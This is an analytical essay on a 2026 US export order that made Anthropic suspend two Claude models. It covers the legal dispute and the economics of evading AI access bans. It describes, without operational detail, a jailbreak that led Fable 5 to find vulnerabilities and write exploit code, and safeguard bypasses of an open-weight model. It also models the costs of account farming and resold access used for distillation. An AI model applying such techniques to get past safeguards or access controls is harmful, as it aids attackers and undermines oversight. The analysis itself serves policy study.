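Anthropic wrote its own rule against Chinese-owned companies and could decide how strictly to check for them. But in June 2026 the US government ordered it to cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models and gave it less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

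### Nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the order set a 90-minute deadline. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business, which also sells Claude, said Anthropic had asked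 it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available.

Some early testers kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to roughly 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, that could still use it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would no longer get access. The Next Web attributes this difference to the export rule. However, the Commerce letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it didn't obviously require Anthropic to withhold the preview from anyone. Either ENISA was due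 to receive Mythos 5, or Anthropic was more cautious than the letter required.

Access returned in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Published accounts give both 18 and 19 days because the order lasted 18 days and Fable 5 came back on the nineteenth day after the shutdown.

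The withdrawal had conditions. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, lists three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The letter doesn't define what would count as a breach or a change in circumstances, and it gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

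### Why nationality is harder to check than location

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". Outside commentators inferred that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. Anthropic confirmed this on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

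This leaves open whether Anthropic could have done it with more time. It had been checking some customers' identity documents since April, but most accounts had never been through such a check. Suppose that 100 million people had wanted to keep using Fable 5. Verifying them all before the deadline would have required:

100,000,000 / (90 × 60) ≈ 18,500 checks a second

Anthropic could instead have switched the models off and restored access to Americans as they proved their citizenship. Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned that people would have to do this to use Anthropic's models. But Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and was trying to get it reversed, so it probably saw little point in building a system to enforce it.

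Even with a perfect geolocation database, IP addresses would have been a poor way to determine who could have access. US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign, so neither a person's location nor their passport is enough to establish whether the order applies to them.

| User | Location shown by IP address | Access under the order |
|---|---|---|
| American in Chicago | United States | Allowed |
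| German in Chicago on a temporary visa | United States | Barred |
| German in Chicago with permanent residence | United States | Allowed |
| American in Berlin | Germany | Unclear |
| German in Berlin | Germany | Barred |

Descriptions of the letter differ, so it is unclear whether the order covered the American in Berlin. Anthropic's summary mentions only foreign nationals, but Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) relays a report that the controls also covered any location outside the United States.

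Business customers make the problem worse. When an American company with employees of many nationalities connects Claude to its own software through the API, Anthropic receives requests from the company's system and may never learn which employee typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that foreign staff could also reach the model indirectly, for example through a sales platform or coding tool that forwards their requests. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the order did not stop an American from sending the model's answers to a foreign colleague.

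Banks can establish a customer's citizenship and employers can check a worker's immigration status, so R Street's conclusion that compliance was "completely impossible" is too strong as a general claim. Such checks would be slow and intrusive, though, and Anthropic would have had to be much stricter than it is about its own regional ban. When someone in Shanghai gets past that ban, Anthropic has failed to enforce a company policy, but a foreign user who got past the June order could have put Anthropic in breach of export law, which carries criminal penalties.

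The letter of 26 June avoided most of these difficulties. It covered the approved organisations' foreign and American employees, and it exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic therefore had to recognise about 100 organisations rather than check each employee's nationality.

### The security dispute

The order followed a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

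Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department's letter didn't mention cybersecurity. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

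Another possible concern was that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested a range of models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the model was more restrictive when legitimate users regained access.

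The tests are a good answer to Amazon's report, but they cover only what this one technique extracted. A better jailbreak might later unlock abilities that weaker models don't have. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks, which remove safeguards across a wide range of tasks, will probably appear eventually. Hoefer argues that a government may reasonably act before it has proof of new danger, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

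Even on that view, nationality is an odd basis for a ban, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal and a foreign attacker could use an American's account. A ban on foreign nationals makes more sense as a defence against foreign governments and laboratories, though it also excludes allies who use the model to protect their own networks.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

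Under US export law, a company that shares controlled technology with a German engineer in Chicago may count as having exported it to Germany. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that this rule best fits a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology. Ordinary access is the hardest case, because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use software on an American company's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to this kind of remote access.

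Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. The government's best counterargument is distillation, which the essay compares to rebuilding a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Rebuilding the code is possible but laborious, and the export rules don't treat sharing the running version with a foreign person in the United States as an export. The comparison is fair for an ordinary user and less convincing for a laboratory that sends Claude millions of requests, but Commerce didn't limit its order to laboratories.

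The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreign nationals from every country. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the statute's public notice process. Kessler later said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

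No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### A closure that no VPN can undo

A VPN would not have helped anyone reach Fable 5 during the shutdown, because Anthropic was refusing requests from every country. Transfer stations didn't help either, since their accounts had also lost the model. No one outside Anthropic could run a copy, because the weights had never left its control. Iranians faced the same problem in July when the national registry suspended Football 360's address. But Iran can't switch off YouTube's servers, so someone with a Starlink terminal could watch videos even during the country's internet shutdowns.

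The closure was complete only because it also cut off everyone the order allowed to use the models. Americans lost access, including companies that used the models to find flaws in their own code. This gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted, though the loss was much smaller than an internet shutdown because other Claude models remained available.

Both governments restored access to approved institutions first, Iran through white SIM cards and Internet Pro, and the United States through its list of organisations. Madory worried that such exceptions in Iran relieve the pressure to reconnect everyone else. This doesn't seem to have happened in the United States, where general access returned five days after the list. Still, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list at any time, so each organisation's access depended on his continued approval.

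The shutdown doesn't show how well people could have evaded a selective ban on Fable 5, because Anthropic never tried to enforce one. If it had readmitted verified Americans, foreigners could have looked for someone to lend or sell them an account, as Claude users in China already do.

### Reactions abroad

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can switch it off. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects these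 and similar responses. Many of them called for more support for the French AI company Mistral, though its models lag behind American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The security dispute supports this, since it was not specifically about Europeans. But under the order, a British hospital had no more access than a Chinese laboratory, and the hospital's managers could not know how long that would last. They could reasonably worry about depending on American models, whatever Washington's motive was.

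The political calls for independence mostly added urgency to existing plans. The European Commission had proposed a package to strengthen the EU's technology industry on 3 June, nine days before the order. One part aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years. Businesses can move faster, and The Information reported that developers who had built products on Fable 5 were looking at open-weight models, partly because they were cheaper.

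In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, says that strict American rules have pushed buyers of night vision equipment, commercial satellites and other products towards foreign suppliers. The 18-day interruption was too short to show whether AI customers would do the same, especially as they could still use other American models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic released the model in September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although comparable US organisations had received it. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, and Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision. ENISA received Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released its successor.

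## Why AI services differ from blocked websites: costs, volume and substitutes

An Iranian who pays for a VPN, a programmer in Shanghai who uses a transfer station and a laboratory that buys thousands of Claude accounts all choose between paying to get round a block and using something else. With AI, the costs arise in different places and the alternatives are better, so Iran's experience applies only partly.

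### A simple model of evasion

Let V be what the banned service is worth to a person each month, S what the best permitted substitute is worth to them, and C the cost of circumvention, which includes effort and risk as well as money. The person evades the ban when:

V − S > C

The left-hand side is V − S because someone who obeys the ban can still use the substitute. A person who finds Claude extremely useful may still not bother to evade a ban on it if a permitted model does nearly as well.

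Suppose that V − S, the value of a blocked service minus the value of its best substitute, differs from person to person and is spread evenly between $0 and $20 a month. If evading the block costs $5 a month, everyone whose V − S is above $5 evades it, which is 75% of people. If better substitutes shrink the range to between $0 and $8, still evenly spread, the share who evade at the same cost falls to about 38%.

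| Range of V − S | Share who evade at a cost of $5 | Share who evade at a cost of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 75% | 25% |
| $0 to $8 | 37.5% | 0% |

In this invented example, better substitutes halve evasion when evading the ban costs $5. Enforcement alone would have to raise that cost to $12.50 to have the same effect. It is a coincidence that the first number is close to the share of Iranian internet users who have a VPN.

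An even spread is probably the least realistic part of the example. Most people ask a chatbot a few questions a week, while some programmers use one all day. Suppose V − S is below $8 for 90 people in 100 and $200 for the other 10, who each use the service 50 times as much. If evading the ban costs $15, only those 10 do it. But they account for 500 of the 590 units of use, so the ban stops 90% of the people and only 15% of the use.

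### Iran's costs and AI's costs

Under Iran's everyday filter, blocked services are worth much more to most people than the substitutes (V − S is large) because their friends and customers are on Telegram and Instagram. The cost of evasion (C) is small because many VPNs are free. The model therefore predicts widespread evasion, which matches the surveys.

A VPN also opens every filtered site at once. Suppose five blocked platforms are each worth $2 a month more to a user than their Iranian substitutes. Nobody would pay $5 a month for a VPN to reach just one of them, but access to all five is worth $10. For an Italian who wanted ChatGPT back in 2023, that one service had to be worth all the trouble of getting a VPN.

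During the shutdowns, the cost of reaching foreign apps rose sharply, and the apps became less valuable to each user as their contacts stopped using them. A chatbot gives the same answers regardless of how many of the user's friends have access to it. If the cost of reaching Claude rises, people should therefore stop using it one by one, starting with those who need it least, and a mass departure is less likely. Teams of programmers who share tools built on Claude are a partial exception.

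The risk part of C is larger for AI. Suppose that a programmer pays $200 for a month of Claude and has a 10% chance of losing the account during that month, on average halfway through. The expected loss is:

0.10 × $100 = $10

That does not include any interrupted work. An Iranian whose VPN fails during a YouTube video loses at most the rest of a much cheaper VPN subscription.

### Text needs little data

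Iran's shutdowns made data expensive, with VPN access costing between $0.88 and $17.65 per gigabyte in April 2026. Prices like these are a serious obstacle to watching videos but hardly matter for a text chat. At an assumed 50 kilobytes per exchange, meaning one question and its answer, a gigabyte carries:

1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000 exchanges

Even at the highest price, an exchange with an AI model costs less than a tenth of a cent. Someone who asked 30 questions a day would use 45 megabytes a month and pay about 79 cents, less than two hours' pay at the minimum wage. An hour of standard-definition video would cost about 37 hours' pay at the same wage.

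Assuming 50 kilobytes per exchange is cautious for plain text. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7.59 kilobytes. At that size, a gigabyte would carry about 130,000 exchanges. But the models tested are now old, and an app or web page adds its own traffic.

Measurements from real phones also suggest that AI apps generally use little data. TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report* puts average use of Google's Gemini app at about 2 megabytes a month, but the app comes installed on Android phones, and many of the people counted probably seldom open it. An app that makes videos used 504 megabytes per person, which would have cost up to $8.90 at Iran's shutdown prices. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports that 29 AI apps together made up 0.31% of all data on one mobile network in autumn 2026,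 up from 0.06% eighteen months earlier.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, need more. In *MINT* (2026), a study of AI's network traffic, a single human request for code led to 24 prompts over 15 minutes. A coding agent may also send the files it is working on with every prompt. If each prompt carried 400 kilobytes, roughly 100,000 tokens of English text, the whole task would take:

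24 × 400 kB = 9.6 MB

A gigabyte would then cover about 100 such tasks, at 1 to 18 cents each. An Iranian freelancer with clients abroad could probably afford that, but frequent dropped connections might be a bigger problem than the price.

A government that makes foreign data scarce will therefore make video unaffordable long before chatbots. It can still stop both by letting no foreign data through, as Iran did in January 2026. When an AI company imposes the ban itself, data prices hardly matter, because users in Shanghai or Milan have ordinary connections. Their difficulty is getting an account that the company will accept.

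### Accounts are the main cost of heavy use

Under a provider block, an account lasts until the company closes it, so its price has to be spread over the exchanges it carries before then:

account cost per exchange = price of an account / exchanges before closure

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. At an assumed price of $5 per account, each exchange would have cost about 0.75 cents. If Anthropic halved the life of every account and each account sent exchanges at the same rate, the cost would double to 1.5 cents.

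| Case | Price of an account | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange | Accounts for 16 million exchanges | Total cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February disclosure | $5 | 670 | 0.75 cents | 24,000 | $120,000 |
| Half the life | $5 | 330 | 1.5 cents | 48,000 | $240,000 |
| A tenth of the life, with a verified identity | $50 | 67 | 75 cents | 240,000 | $12 million |

Only the exchanges and accounts in the first row are Anthropic's figures. Even so, the table suggests that faster closures alone would do little to stop a laboratory, since $240,000 is a small sum for a company that trains large models. The added cost matters even less if the laboratory also pays for tokens. With tokens at 5 cents per exchange, halving the life of the accounts raises the total cost per exchange from 5.75 to 6.5 cents, or by 13%.

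Anthropic can do more by combining faster closures with checks that make each account expensive. In the last row of the table, a laboratory would need 240,000 people's identities, and it might not find that many people even if it could afford to pay them. Suppliers would presumably charge more as identities became harder to find. The same checks would apply to millions of eligible customers, and a larger trade in identities would harm more of the people recruited for it.

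A company's ordinary use of Claude can run into this problem too. Suppose it has 1,000 engineers who each make 200 exchanges a day. At 670 exchanges per account, it would go through about 300 accounts every day. A single corporate account in the name of a Singapore subsidiary is much more convenient. Closing individual accounts wouldn't stop this use, so Anthropic would have to find out who owns the subsidiary.

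At the opposite extreme, a scientist who wants one abstract edited has almost no use for the remaining 669 exchanges on a $5 account. Account closures therefore most affect heavy Claude users who have no reseller to replace their lost accounts.

### When the way round is cheaper than the service

Because Chinese resellers typically charge 10% to 30% of Anthropic's official prices, C can be negative for heavy users of Claude.

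To include this in the model, let V be what Claude is worth to a person after they have paid the official price, and let C be the extra cost of the resold version. Consider a programmer whose monthly use would cost $100 from Anthropic and $14 from a transfer station. Suppose that the programmer would pay $40 to avoid the reseller's risks, such as leaked code or a cheaper model under Claude's name. The extra cost is:

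$14 + $40 − $100 = −$46

This programmer might buy resold Claude even if a Chinese model were the better choice at Anthropic's full price. For example, a V − S of −$20 would still be greater than −$46. A transfer station's customers therefore can't all be counted as evidence that the ban creates demand.

The result depends on the kind of work, because stations lose Anthropic's discount for repeated material. With the 90% repetition assumed in the earlier example, work that costs $100 from Anthropic costs about $74 from the station. Adding the same $40 for risk brings the total to about $114, so evasion costs this programmer about $14 more than buying from Anthropic.

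An AI company could raise C without requiring identity documents, for instance by offering less free credit or setting tighter limits on the flat-rate plans that resellers share among their customers. These changes would also cost legitimate customers money, but wouldn't reduce their privacy.

### Models that no geofence reaches

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker cannot check the user's location, close an account or switch the model off. A ban on Claude makes no difference to a person who already has a good enough model on their own machine.

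The best of these models don't fit on a personal computer, though. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each. At the shutdown's VPN prices, an Iranian would have paid between about $970 and $19,400 to download it. But one copy can serve a whole university or company, and people can pass it on by disk without using the internet.

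Most people will instead use an open-weight model through a company that runs it. That company can refuse customers just as Anthropic does, but any other company with enough chips can offer the same model. Smaller models can run at home but are less capable. *Open-weight models*, a running summary of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

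How well open-weight models can replace closed ones depends largely on how far they trail them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each open-weight model, he took its score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot in China. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

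The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Several well-known earlier models were two to six months behind at release.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. In computer security, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (Britain's AI Security Institute) had found a somewhat smaller gap for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with published questions from those with secret ones.

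| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
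| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The last row is a reason for caution about the shorter estimates. A developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions like those in a public test, and its scores will then overstate how well it does everyday work. This would fit Qian's June estimate that Chinese models were six to nine months behind.

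A lag in months is also a poor measure of what a particular user loses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones can. In September, only closed models could handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, but either kind could handle shorter ones. By that estimate, V − S is close to zero for someone who wants an email translated or a short program fixed, but it may be hundreds of dollars a month for a programmer who gives the model a day's work at a time.

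Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also calculates that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on another general index. The lower price raises S further. But this comparison uses official prices, and a Chinese programmer can often buy resold Claude for even less.

Iranians might gain more from open-weight models than any other group discussed in the earlier sections. A copy hosted inside the country avoids both American companies' refusal to serve Iranians and the government's internet shutdowns. But whoever runs the copy can read users' questions, and people who distrust Iranian messaging apps have the same reasons to distrust an Iranian chatbot.

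### How the US chip rule could widen the gap

Chinese laboratories make many of the best open-weight models and get much of their computing power from abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals.

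*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. The bureau, which is the US Commerce Department's export control agency, decides applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

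Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

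Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so the rule could greatly restrict training. It does much less to stop people from using existing models. Ergo's parameters would fit in the memory of about 14 H100s, so 760 chips could hold around 50 copies. The rule also doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports early signs of the effect on training. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and people familiar with the company say the interval could double or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Suppose that each new Moonshot model still came out 64 days behind the frontier. The lag would grow until the next release:

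- with a release every 6 months: from 64 to about 246 days, or 5 months on average
- with a release every 12 months: from 64 to about 429 days, or 8 months on average

The gap could be larger if less computing power also made each new model weaker, or smaller if other laboratories released good models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, mentions a possible lag of up to nine months.

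Zhipu has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One of the anonymous sources attributes the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that restrictions on Claude can affect people who never use it. Labs that evade the ban put some of what they extract into models that anyone can download. When Anthropic makes distillation harder, those models improve more slowly, so S rises more slowly.

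The chip rule may therefore increase evasion of the ban on Claude. In the invented example, V − S ranges from $0 to $8, and 37.5% of people evade the ban when doing so costs $5. If slower progress in China raised the top of the range to $12, 58% would evade it.

American open-weight models limit how far behind users in China can fall. If Chinese models fell nine months behind, a programmer in Shanghai could switch to Ergo, which was about six months behind in early December. The US government could try to prevent this by restricting the release of weights, but according to Mozilla, it debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The new chip rule also removes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created.

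Some companies will also likely get around the rule. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, much as Anthropic has to, but a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. Moving a large training run is still harder than moving a chat account, because thousands of chips have to work together in one place for weeks. Congress has tried to regulate remote use more directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill that has passed the House of Representatives twice, but industry groups and foreign governments are wary of it.

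### Fewer evaders, but less to withhold

Good substitutes lead fewer people to evade a ban, but they also give people much of what the ban was supposed to keep from them. The model can quantify both effects. Each person loses V − S if they give up the service, or C if they evade the ban.

| At a cost of $5 | V − S from $0 to $20 | V − S from $0 to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who give up the service | 25% | 62.5% |
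| Average loss among those who give it up | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Average loss over everyone | $4.38 | $3.44 |
| Average loss if nobody could evade | $10 | $4 |

Measured by the number of people it keeps out, the ban looks far more successful in the right-hand column, but people lose less because of it. In both columns, the people it keeps out are those who would miss the service least. Perfect enforcement would also achieve less than half as much once the substitutes had improved. A low evasion rate can therefore mean either that a ban is strict or only that few people want the blocked service.

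How much substitutes matter depends on what the ban is for. Italy's order was meant to address OpenAI's handling of personal data, and it would have done so just as well if every Italian had switched to another chatbot. A ban meant to keep a dangerous ability from hostile users fails if they can get the same ability elsewhere.

Uren (2026) makes this argument about computer security in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He published it on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department restored approved organisations' access to Mythos 5, and agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that such abilities could no longer be reserved for well-meaning users. Later events partly support him. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November, it scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Had the June order stayed in force, foreigners could have downloaded a model with a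 higher general score within 145 days.

A delay can still be valuable, so "moot" is too strong. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, the first comparable model that anyone could download, arrived about five months after Anthropic announced the preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which chose the limited release and competes with Zhipu, but Barry's independent estimate of the gap is close to theirs.

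Finding a software flaw protects people only after they install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Five months may be enough to repair a widely used browser, but it is less likely to be enough for a hospital's old equipment.

A criminal may even find the substitute more useful than the banned model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of those techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous security and biology tasks in a safety group's evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Claude refuses a request and GLM carries it out, V − S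 is negative and the criminal has no reason to evade Anthropic's ban. Anthropic also loses the chance to notice the request and report it.

Unlike ordinary users, laboratories that want to distil Claude need answers from a model better than their own, and an open-weight model that is months behind can't supply them. Kimi, for example, is little use to Moonshot as a substitute, because Moonshot made it. So as substitutes improve, ordinary users should lose interest in evasion sooner than laboratories do. Laboratories, which Anthropic most wants to keep out, will then make up a growing share of those still trying to get in.
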